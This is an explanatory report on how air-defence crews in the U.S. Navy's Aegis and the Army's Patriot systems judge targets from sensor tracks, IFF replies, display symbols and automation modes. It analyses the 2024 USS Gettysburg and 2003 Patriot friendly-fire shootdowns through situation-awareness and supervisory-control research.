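# Information displays, automation and commander judgment in military weapon-control systems

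## From sensor signal to firing order

An air-defence system uses sensors, computers, weapons and people to find aircraft and missiles, work out which are threats, and shoot those down. Aegis is the U.S. Navy's system for cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot is the U.S. Army's mobile land system. The crew of an Aegis ship works in the combat information centre (CIC), a room where displays show sensor data and the captain or a deputy decides on engagements. A Patriot crew works in a shelter on a truck. Both crews rarely see what they shoot at, and judge from symbols, numbers and recommendations that machines produce.

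Commanders sometimes judge wrongly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew took for a fighter, in 2003 Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, and in 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter. The steps between the radar echo and the order to fire determine what a commander could have known in such cases. Suppose an unidentified aircraft is 80 kilometres from a warship and flying straight at it at 250 metres a second, about the speed of a jet airliner.

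### Detection and tracking

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) sorts a warship's air-defence equipment into components that detect, control and engage. Identification and the decision to engage belong to the control components. Detection starts with a radar pulse and its echo. The echo's delay gives the object's distance, and the beam's direction gives its bearing. Land, waves and rain also return echoes, so a single echo is not enough to identify an aircraft. Software therefore compares each new measurement with earlier ones and groups those that could have come from a single moving object. This produces a track, which is a running record of one detected object with a number, position, course, speed and assigned identity.

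Even the position and speed in a good track are calculations. A filter blends each new measurement with the estimate so far. If new measurements get little weight, the track is smooth and useful for long predictions but lags when the aircraft turns or dives. If they get a lot of weight, the track follows the manoeuvre but jitters. The weighting can therefore affect whether a commander sees that an aircraft is descending. Bath explains that most combat systems filter the same measurements heavily to predict an intercept point and lightly to match new measurements to existing tracks.

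In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, Hew (2017), an analyst at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, distinguishes two kinds of sensor. An extended human sensor, such as a video camera, conveys its measurements to a person as if that person stood where the sensor stands. An object-inferencing sensor applies an algorithm to its measurements and delivers the conclusion that an object exists. Radar, for example, infers an object when the returning energy is sufficiently concentrated in space, time and frequency. A camera with face-detection software also belongs to this second class.

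The difference affects the display because people viewing a picture do the recognising themselves and may notice that something looks odd, while a conclusion has no appearance of its own, so the designer must represent it with a symbol. Hew regards symbols as inevitable for this reason. That is a little strong for radar as such, because early operators looked at raw echoes on a cathode-ray tube and did the inferring themselves, but it holds well enough for modern systems. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the Aegis radar has a capacity of more than 100 targets, far too many for a crew to judge echo by echo. Cameras can't replace radar because radar reaches much further.

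### Identification

The track now has a position and a speed but no identity, because radar gives little indication of whose aircraft it has detected. To identify the aircraft, crews use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Unlike a radar echo, which doesn't depend on the pilot's cooperation, an IFF reply requires a working transponder that somebody has switched on and set. The content of the reply depends on the IFF mode.

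| Mode | Content of the reply | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short code for the aircraft's mission or type | Military |
| 2 | Four-digit code for the individual aircraft or its unit | Military |
| 3/A | Four-digit code that air traffic controllers assign | Civil and military |
| C | Pressure altitude | Civil and military |
| S | Address unique to the aircraft, with further data on request | Civil and military |
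| 4 | Encrypted answer that requires the right key | U.S. and allied military |
| 5 | Encrypted successor to Mode 4; can add identity and position | U.S. and allied military |

Despite its name, identification friend or foe (IFF) has no mode that identifies a foe. A valid Mode 4 or Mode 5 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is only weak evidence about its identity, because the transponder may have failed, the crew may have loaded an expired key, or the aircraft's wing may be blocking the antenna. Airliners never reply in Mode 4 or 5, so those modes cannot distinguish them from enemy bombers.

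An aircraft that does not answer an identification query can still be more likely friendly than hostile. In a hypothetical case, 98 of every 100 approaching aircraft are friendly and 2 are hostile, 5 per cent of friendly transponders fail to answer, and no hostile aircraft answers. For every 100 aircraft, about 4.9 friendly and 2 hostile ones would then be silent, so a silent aircraft would be friendly roughly 70 per cent of the time.

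A pilot can send a wrong reply by dialing the wrong digits, and an enemy can send one by setting a civil code, since Mode 3 has no encryption. The equipment matches replies to tracks by direction and distance, so it can also display one aircraft's reply beside another aircraft's symbol.

Crews therefore look for other evidence. The *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, lists the track's flight history and reports from airborne radar aircraft among the other sources available to a Patriot crew. On Navy ships, much of the evidence is weighed according to identification doctrine, which Bath describes as a collection of rules that define what additional sensor evidence would settle an identity in a given context. But as of 2020, Bath saw little quantitative integration of intelligence about a coming attack with the ship's own sensor data,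 so people had to do much of the combining in their heads.

### Who does what, and how units share a track

Calfee (2003), in *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, lists eleven air-defence positions in a cruiser's CIC. Separate people are responsible for the radar (radar systems controller), identification (identification supervisor), tracks received from other units (tactical information coordinator) and missiles (missile systems supervisor). Above them, an anti-air warfare coordinator runs the air battle and a tactical action officer acts for the captain. A cruiser that directs the air defence of a whole battle group has two of each of these senior officers, one for the ship and one for the force. The officer who authorises a shot has therefore usually handled little of the evidence personally, and relies on what colleagues say and what the display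 shows.

A Patriot battery does the same work with fewer people. In its engagement control station, a tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, while a tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. (Bertuccelli took these roles from a newspaper interview.) One level up, the battalion has a control centre with two more consoles, for a tactical director and an assistant. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an older U.S. Army field manual, the battalion and the brigade above it generally keep one voice circuit for identification and another for engagements, alongside an automatic data link.

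A data link is a radio or cable connection over which computers exchange tracks in set formats. A second ship that has the approaching aircraft on its radar can send the track over Link 16, the jam-resistant network that American and allied ships, aircraft and ground units share. The aircraft then appears on the first ship's display even if the first ship's radar has not found it. This helps only if all units hold the same track number, position and identity for the same object, and Bath lists many reasons why they may not. Sources describe their accuracy differently. Networks deliver data late, with biases, or with gaps, and ships of different ages follow different numbering and identification rules. One aircraft can then appear as two tracks. A mistaken identity can also spread over the link, and the receiving crew gets the label without the observation behind it.

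According to the field manual, a Patriot battery has only the system's internal link, while its battalion holds the connections to other services and to higher command. A battery that loses contact with its battalion therefore loses most of the wider air picture.

### What the symbol shows

The display shows the track as a symbol. American forces follow a common standard for these symbols, MIL-STD-2525. Its current edition is the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022), but the details here come from the 2014 edition. The Naval Surface Warfare Center, Dahlgren Division, has also written guidance on adapting the standard to shipboard displays, so the symbols on a particular console may differ.

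A symbol has a frame, a fill colour, an icon and text. The shape of the frame shows the object's identity and its domain, such as air or sea surface. The fill colour also shows identity: yellow for unknown, cyan for friend, green for neutral and red for hostile. The icon shows the kind of object, and is filled white for civil aircraft and black for military aircraft. The text around an air symbol's frame can give the track number, IFF code, aircraft type, altitude, speed and engagement status.

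A hostile track is one whose characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces, but the Department of Defense adds that the designation "does not necessarily imply clearance to engage." A suspect track is only potentially hostile. A suspect air track that obeys air traffic rules or follows a recognised traffic pattern, as an airliner does, is called a "zombie". Suspect and hostile tracks are both red, and an operator tells them apart by the line of the frame.

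The symbol expresses certainty only through these coarse categories, which separate friend from assumed friend and hostile from suspect. It also shows almost none of the evidence behind the classification, apart from the IFF code and a few words that could go in two free-text fields of twenty characters each. A red frame looks the same whether the classification rests on a visual sighting or on one ambiguous reply.

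The standard has a field for this purpose, an evaluation rating that combines a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source with a digit from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the report. It also has a field for date and time. The list of text fields for air symbols includes neither. An optional ellipse can show uncertainty about position, but there is no equivalent for uncertainty about identity.

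A display can also hide the age of its data by using dead reckoning, which plots an object where it would be now if its course and speed had not changed since the last report. The symbol's frame still marks that position as "present", and only an optional dotted trail shows that the position was calculated.

Displays leave information out because labeling dozens of tracks in full would make the screen unreadable, and the department advises designers to show only essential text. An operator can often call up more about a selected track, but that takes time, and the operator has to suspect that there is something to look for.

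### From threat to firing order

Threat evaluation means judging what the aircraft could do and how soon. The crew and the computer compare the track's identity, type and movement with operational doctrine, the rules for engagement decisions. Most weapons need a better track than surveillance provides, so the radar spends more of its time on this aircraft. Weapon assignment, the next step, is the choice of a missile, a gun or electronic jamming, based on what could stop the threat, what is in stock and how well each is likely to work.

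Designers prefer several chances to hit. In Bath's simplified formula, the probability of destroying a whole raid is [1 − (1 − p)^L]^N, where N is the number of attackers, L is the number of defensive layers and p is the chance that one layer kills one attacker. The formula assumes that every attempt is independent. For five attackers and p = 0.7, one layer destroys the whole raid about 17 per cent of the time and three layers about 87 per cent. This is a reason to shoot early, which leaves less time to identify the target.

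The firing order is the last step in the sequence. In Patriot, the weapons control computer sends a launch command to a launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio. The radar picks up the missile in flight, and the computer steers it towards the target until the missile's own seeker acquires the target.

The operating mode determines how much of this process a person carries out. The Navy's specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, calls for a description of manual, semi-automatic and automatic ways to pair a threat with a weapon. In manual operation, a person chooses the weapon and orders the shot. In semi-automatic operation, the computer prepares the engagement and a person approves it. In automatic operation, the computer can complete the engagement itself.

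Aegis operators set the limits of automation with doctrine statements, which define automatic actions for targets that meet stated conditions. A statement might cover only fast, low tracks inside a given sector. Whoever writes the conditions therefore makes part of the judgment hours before an engagement. Bertuccelli describes a simpler division in Patriot. In automatic mode, the system engages without crew input. In semi-automatic mode, it prompts the crew for a response, which is slower and requires them to process more information.

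A person is commonly said to be in the loop if they must approve each engagement, on the loop if they can veto it, and out of the loop if they have no part in it after activation. Patriot's crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode they are on the loop, provided that they are watching and can still intervene. These terms describe a person's authority, not whether they have the time or information to use it.

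### How many seconds remain

For the aircraft at 80 kilometres, the time left for judgment is

T = (D − I)/v − I/u − m

where D is the detection range, I the shortest distance at which the captain will accept an intercept, v the closing speed, u the average speed of the defending missile and m the time for all other steps. Let I be 20 kilometres and u 800 metres a second. For m, take 40 seconds from Bertuccelli's rough figures for Patriot: 20 for detection and 20 for selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile. The aircraft needs 240 seconds to reach the 20-kilometre line and the missile needs 25 seconds to get there. That leaves 175 seconds. Bertuccelli allows 10 to 60 seconds for verifying and identifying a target, so the crew has time to be careful.

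If the captain moves the first intercept out to 35 kilometres to leave room for a second missile, T falls from 175 seconds to 96. If instead the aircraft flies twice as fast, T falls to 55 seconds, a loss of more than two thirds, because the fixed steps take as long as before. If the aircraft flies at the original speed but so low that the radar first detects it at 40 kilometres, the crew has 15 seconds to query the transponder, read the reply, check it against known flights and tell the officer who gives the order.

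## Situation awareness and the USS Gettysburg shootdown

A crew with enough time and an accurate display can still be wrong about what is flying towards it. Researchers who study how people work with machines treat this as a problem of situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and anticipating what comes next. In December 2024 the crew of USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser like Vincennes, fired two missiles at American fighters, destroying one aircraft and narrowly missing another. Navy investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness".

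### Perception, comprehension and projection

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force, set out the most widely used account of situation awareness in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). She divides it into three levels. Level 1, perception, is noticing the relevant facts, such as a track's altitude or a missing IFF reply. Level 2, comprehension, is working out what those facts mean together, given the person's goals. For example, an aircraft that descends towards a carrier and answers in Mode 5 is probably coming in to land. Level 3, projection, is predicting what will happen next, early enough to act.

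The levels build on each other, but people don't always go through them in order. Their existing beliefs direct where they look, so a crew that expects missiles will search for missiles and may take an ambiguous track for one.

The same levels of situation awareness apply to the fighter crews that the cruiser fired on over the Red Sea. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the first pilot saw a missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a drone or cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the ships. He had perceived the launch correctly but misunderstood what the target was, which was an error of comprehension. When the missile turned towards the jet, the crew understood that they were the target, judged that it would hit, and ejected. About a minute later, a second crew saw another missile turn towards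 them. They were also ready to eject, but the pilot saw the missile's motor burn out and waited, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

Both crews understood the danger but chose differently. Investigators found the first crew's ejection justified. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they said the second crew would have been justified in ejecting too. Endsley separates situation awareness from decision-making because people who understand a situation can still choose badly. People who misunderstand a situation can also be lucky. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea targeted an American drone by mistake, but its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, according to a Business Insider article that Ubirata Online reposted.

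Situation awareness also differs from having more data. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that Gettysburg was the first ship of its class to go through a deep modernisation, which upgraded its air-defence equipment and made it the most advanced cruiser of that class in service. Better sensors help with Level 1 if they work and someone looks at the right part of the screen, but they can make Level 2 harder by giving the crew more to sort through.

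### How researchers measure it

Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) to measure situation awareness. While operators work through a simulated mission, the experimenter freezes the simulation at moments they can't predict, blanks the displays and asks questions. An air-defence crew might have to mark the position of every aircraft, say which are friendly, and say which will come within missile range in the next two minutes. The experimenter then compares the answers with what the simulator recorded. Each question tests one of the three levels, so the experimenter can tell a crew that missed a track from one that saw it but misunderstood it.

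The method's main weakness is that the freeze interrupts the task and tests what operators remember, when a skilled operator may simply know where to look. The psychologist Francis Durso and his colleagues therefore developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The experimenter asks a question once the operator signals that they are ready, and measures how long they take to answer correctly. An operator who finds the answer quickly scores well without having memorised it. The questions still add to the operator's work.

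A cheaper approach is to ask people to rate themselves. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which Taylor introduced in 1990, operators rate how much the situation demanded of their attention (D), how much attention they had to supply (S) and how well they understood what was going on (U). The score is

SA = U − (D − S)

Someone who is confidently wrong rates their understanding (U) highly and gets a high score. Self-ratings are useful for learning how a display feels to its users, but they can't detect the false confidence that matters most in a friendly-fire case.

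### The night of 21 December 2024

Gettysburg commanded the air defence of the strike group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, but had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. A ten-day exercise meant to bring the ships together before the deployment was cut to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). One strike group official told investigators that "we never really got a chance to learn from the integration".

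The cruiser rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later the group launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. Gettysburg had taken no part in the planning, and members of its CIC team did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. Air Force Times reports that the air wing sent its air-defence briefing to only some of the units involved.

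Link 16 then failed for about three hours. It came back more than two hours before the shooting, so the outage alone can't explain the mistake, but investigators found that the link had been performing badly for weeks. The Houthis answered the strikes with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned more of the fighters to defend the ships. The change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors to voice concern.

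Once the attack seemed to be over, the defending fighters received orders to return to the carrier. At the same time, the watch was changing in Gettysburg's CIC. The ship's helicopter was also landing, and the crew had to reduce main radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, a carrier aircraft that searches from above, had a fault, and Gettysburg's IFF was also malfunctioning.

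Crew members told investigators that the IFF had failed on and off during the deployment. Sometimes the display kept showing old replies, sometimes it did not show the encrypted Mode 5 replies, and sometimes the replies did not match the tracks in the ship's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. Yet the people on watch that night did not know the IFF was not working. The faults had not been properly reported up the chain of command, TWZ writes.

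The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Two returning fighters appeared on the displays as "unknown", and the CIC team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time the cruiser fired one missile at each. The team also targeted a third fighter but did not fire at it.

At 11:25 the strike group's legal adviser noticed blue tracks, which mark friendly forces, where the group had recorded a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word for suspected friendly fire, "bittersweet". But for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the duty officer who oversaw the fight, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire did go out, but that people ignored or didn't hear them.

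### Which level failed

Endsley's levels give a way to sort these failures, although some of them belong to no level.

| Failure | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced coverage of the ship's radar; fault in the E-2D's radar | 1, perception | The crew had less data on the aircraft, and had it later |
| Degraded Link 16 | 1, perception | Data that friendly aircraft send about themselves did not arrive reliably |
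| IFF replies old, missing or unmatched | 1, perception | The best evidence of a friend was not on the screen |
| Crew unaware of the IFF fault | 2, comprehension | A missing reply looked like evidence about the aircraft |
| Belief that all friendly aircraft had landed | 2, comprehension | It ruled out the correct explanation |
| "Unknown" tracks taken for missiles | 2, comprehension | The crew read a lack of identity as a hostile identity |
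| Plan for the aircraft's return not understood | 3, projection | The crew could not predict when friendly jets would approach |
| Surprise at the early Houthi attack and the fighters' new task | 3, projection | Events had left the plan that the captain had in mind |
| Change of watch | Background | A handover can lose facts at any level |
| Seven of 45 days with the group | Background | It left little practice in reading the group's habits |
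| Almost five minutes without a cease-fire order | Mostly decision | Word of possible friendly fire was already spreading |

Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, classified the awareness errors in reports to a NASA safety database and found that about three-quarters were Level 1 errors, or failures of perception. Perception failures were also serious on Gettysburg, but they don't fully explain the shots. "Unknown" was a fair label for two tracks that the ship could not identify, but the crew wrongly treated it as evidence that the tracks were missiles.

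A short calculation shows how much the crew's ignorance of the IFF fault could matter. The odds that a silent aircraft is friendly are

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence | friend) / P(silence | hostile)

Suppose the crew thinks that nearly all the jets are aboard and puts the odds that a new track is friendly at 1 to 9. Suppose also that when the ship's IFF is working, 1 friendly aircraft in 20 fails to answer it and no hostile aircraft answers. Silence then lowers the odds to 1 to 180. If the IFF has in fact failed completely, friendly and hostile aircraft are equally silent, so the odds should stay at 1 to 9. If the crew also knows that fighters are still returning and starts from even odds, the odds should stay even.

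These numbers are invented, and the IFF fault on Gettysburg was intermittent, not total, but they illustrate how two false beliefs can combine. A crew that knew about the returning jets but still trusted the IFF would have put the odds that the aircraft was friendly at only 1 to 20. Correcting just one of the beliefs would not have made "friendly" the more likely answer, though it should have made a careful officer want another check.

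The returning jets' behaviour would not have easily distinguished them from missiles. An aircraft preparing to land on a carrier flies towards the ships and loses height, much as an attacking missile can, and this crew had just fought off real missiles. Endsley identifies reliance on default values, the general expectations people use when they lack specific information, as one source of comprehension errors. Investigators described almost the same thing when they wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Breaking Defense reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which resembles automation bias.

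The table does not count the five minutes without a cease-fire order as a failure of situation awareness, because information about a possible friendly-fire incident was already spreading when they began. The delay can't have caused the first hit, and only an order within seconds could have prevented the second launch. The delay mattered most for the third fighter, which the cruiser had already targeted.

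### The verdict and the repairs

The Navy released a heavily redacted, 152-page version of the investigation on 4 December 2025. News outlets quote its best-known sentence differently. Breaking Defense and The Aviationist quote investigators as calling the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". TWZ, which prints a much longer passage around the phrase, has "neither responsible nor prudent". The phrases may come from different pages, or one may be a copying error. The difference matters because "reasonable" usually invites a comparison with what another competent officer would have done, while "responsible" sounds more like a judgment of the captain's conduct.

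The articles also quote a second sentence differently. TWZ quotes investigators as writing that the captain's "decision" to fire was wrong when measured "against the totality of information" he had, while the Business Insider article has "decisions" and "across". In every version, investigators thought the ship had enough information to avoid the mistake. They also wrote that earlier actions and decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained him, and that his CIC team could not help him regain awareness. The Navy relieved him in January 2025.

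Public explanations differ widely on how much equipment contributed to the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing factors: too little integrated training, a lack of cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. The Aviationist goes further, stating that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also describes the IFF malfunction and the fault in the E-2D's radar. That claim is hard to accept unless "mechanical" excludes electronics and software.

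The Navy's spending suggests that the technical faults mattered. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system. Another officer said that the IFF problem also affected other ships, "across the board", and that the Navy had worked with its contractors to fix the software. He said the wider software clean-up was still under way. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

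Repaired software puts more correct replies on the screen, which helps with perception, but it does less for a crew that doesn't know when the equipment has failed again. To know that, the crew would need a display that shows the IFF's status beside the tracks that depend on it, or someone assigned to monitor it. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the $55 million paid for either measure. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, placed part of the responsibility above the ship, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group, including the state of its equipment and its crews' proficiency.

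### Does "lost situation awareness" explain anything?

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness belongs in an investigation's findings. John Flach, a psychologist, warned in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995) that the concept invites circular reasoning, in which investigators infer from a crew's error that it had lost situation awareness, then use that loss to explain the error. Flach accepted the term as a name for a problem worth studying but objected to treating it as a cause.

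Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argue that such labels replace one large, vague term with another instead of breaking it down into something an investigator could observe. The labels are also hard to prove wrong, since almost any mistake fits them. In other work, Dekker adds that "lost awareness" often means only that the crew did not know what the investigator now knows.

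An inquiry into an American bombing in Afghanistan illustrates the objection to citing poor situational awareness as a cause of error. A B-1B bomber supporting ground troops killed five American soldiers and one Afghan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the investigating officer blamed failures that "resulted in poor situational awareness and improper target identification". That phrase adds little to the fact that the team hit the wrong people. The inquiry also found that the controller directing the strike was mistaken about the bomber's targeting capability. This finding identifies a specific error and suggests a remedy.

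A related criticism draws on *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006), in which Neville Stanton and colleagues treat awareness as spread across people and equipment, with no one person holding all of it. Gettysburg fits this description well. Several crew members had seen the IFF fail earlier in the deployment, and people on the carrier knew that jets were still in the air, but this knowledge did not reach the officers who needed it. To say that the captain lost awareness attributes to one person a failure that lay largely in how information passed between people.

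Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to such criticism in a 2008 paper defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that situation awareness is more than a label because researchers can measure it before anyone makes a mistake. They also argued that the reasoning isn't circular, since a SAGAT score compares an operator's answers with a known truth and does not depend on how the mission ends. In a 1990 experiment by Endsley, fighter pilots who could report an enemy aircraft when the simulation froze were about three times as likely to shoot it down later.

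The later evidence linking situation awareness to performance is weaker than its summaries suggest. Endsley's review of studies that used SAGAT or SPAM, published online in 2019, reported strong links between the two. Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the same studies and found that the review's averages included only statistically significant results, which left out half of the reported effects. They calculated that this made the average link look 56 per cent larger than it was in the full set. The link was still positive, which supports the claim that awareness helps performance, but not the claim that low awareness is the likely cause of any particular error.

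Nobody froze Gettysburg's displays at 11:24 p.m. to question the watch team, so the laboratory evidence can't support the phrase "low situational awareness" in the Navy's verdict. The investigation is more convincing where it states specific beliefs. Somebody could have asked the watch team how many friendly aircraft were still flying, whether Mode 5 replies were showing at that moment, and how long the main radar's coverage had been reduced. Each question had a correct answer, and a wrong one would have indicated whether to fix the software, the handover between watches or the way the strike group shared its plan. Used this way, the three levels help investigators look for exactly what a crew did not know.

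U.S. Central Command described the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 as apparent friendly fire. An analysis of this kind isn't yet possible for that incident because the public record does not establish what the people who fired saw on their displays, or whether an identification system, a data link or a procedure failed.

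## Supervising automated engagement: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two earlier friendly-fire cases have a fuller public record. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units shot down a British Tornado strike aircraft and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 fighter, killing three aircrew, after Patriot computers classified a track as an incoming missile. The crews' main job was to watch the computers and step in if something went wrong, a role engineers call supervisory control. Researchers had described the weaknesses of this role well before the war.

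### Sharing control with a computer

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea of supervisory control from a problem in space flight. Signals can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so people on the ground can't steer it moment by moment. Sheridan suggested that people set the goals and the spacecraft's computer do the steering. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies the idea to air defence and quotes his definition, in which operators are "continually programming and receiving information from a computer" that senses and acts on the process they are controlling. A Patriot crew works with its computer in much the same way.

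People and computers can divide the work in many ways. Sheridan's scale has ten levels.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator |
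| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Does everything and ignores the operator |

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at level 5 and its automatic mode at level 6.

A single level of automation describes a whole system poorly, because a computer can do most of one part of a job and little of another. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore divided the job into four stages and argued that designers can automate each stage to a different level.

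| Stage | Example in Patriot | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Searching with the radar | Computer | Computer |
| Analysing information | Classifying a track as an aircraft or a missile | Computer | Computer |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing whether to engage | Computer recommends, crew decides | Computer decides, crew can veto |
| Carrying out the decision | Launching and guiding the interceptor | Computer, once the crew approves | Computer |

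In both modes, the computer classifies the track before the crew considers whether to fire. A crew in semi-automatic mode has full authority over the shot, but may have had no part in concluding that the target is a missile. Both shootdowns in 2003 began with a target being wrongly identified as a missile.

### Why supervision is difficult

A supervisor spends most of a shift waiting for a rare event. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Hawley and colleagues cite later studies that found even highly motivated operators struggle to watch a quiet display attentively for more than about half an hour. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the job as "23 hours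 and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." After the shootdowns, he asked for research on the problem.

Supervisors also lose practice. Operators who no longer do a task by hand get worse at it, notice faults later and take longer to resume control. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the parts of a job they can specify in advance and leave operators the rest, including the rare and confusing cases. Those cases need the most skill, but operators who mostly watch routine work have few chances to develop it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and she wondered where the next generation would learn those skills.

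She also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions. If designers install a computer because it handles more data than a person can, and faster, the operator can't redo the calculation in time to catch a mistake. The operator can only use other evidence to judge whether the result is plausible. Simulators can help people prepare only for faults that somebody has anticipated. According to experiments that Hawley and colleagues cite, high reliability can make a failure worse, because people who rarely see the machine fail are less prepared when it does.

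Manual control is still not a realistic alternative against ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of work on Patriot and similar systems, argues that such engagements are too fast and complex for people to take part in every step. He places Patriot on a "dangerous middle ground", where the automation is not good enough to work alone and people are bad at stepping in when it fails.

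### How automatic mode became normal

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system that briefly defended against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Once people gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer did most of the rest. That design was reasonable for a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, but Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement rules "brittle", meaning they cope badly with unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

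Practice changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley heard several accounts of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none of them, and the Army came home very confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic "have atrophied". Bainbridge's argument predicts such a loss, although the Army's choice of what to teach also contributed.

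The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, says that Patriot's task in the 2003 war was to stop ballistic missiles and that it had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions, and this exception led to the first shootdown.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

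The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at night. It had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

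The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The computer had classified the track from its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Because its criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, they were so broad that they also fitted a Tornado descending to land. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

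The crew queried the track's IFF and got no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not indicate. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 successfully before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the aircrew could use it only if they knew theirs had failed.

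The missing reply therefore counted twice, first as one of the computer's criteria for displaying a missile and then as the result of the crew's check. The check added little evidence, since a Tornado with a dead transponder would have produced both results.

The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had no data link and no wider view of the air traffic. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The crew also lacked the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, but the codes would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working, and a power failure could have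 disabled both modes.

The inquiry says the crew had about one minute, but Hawley (2007) says less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The inquiry's figure is safer to use because it comes from a detailed reconstruction, while Hawley mentions his in passing when discussing ballistic missiles.

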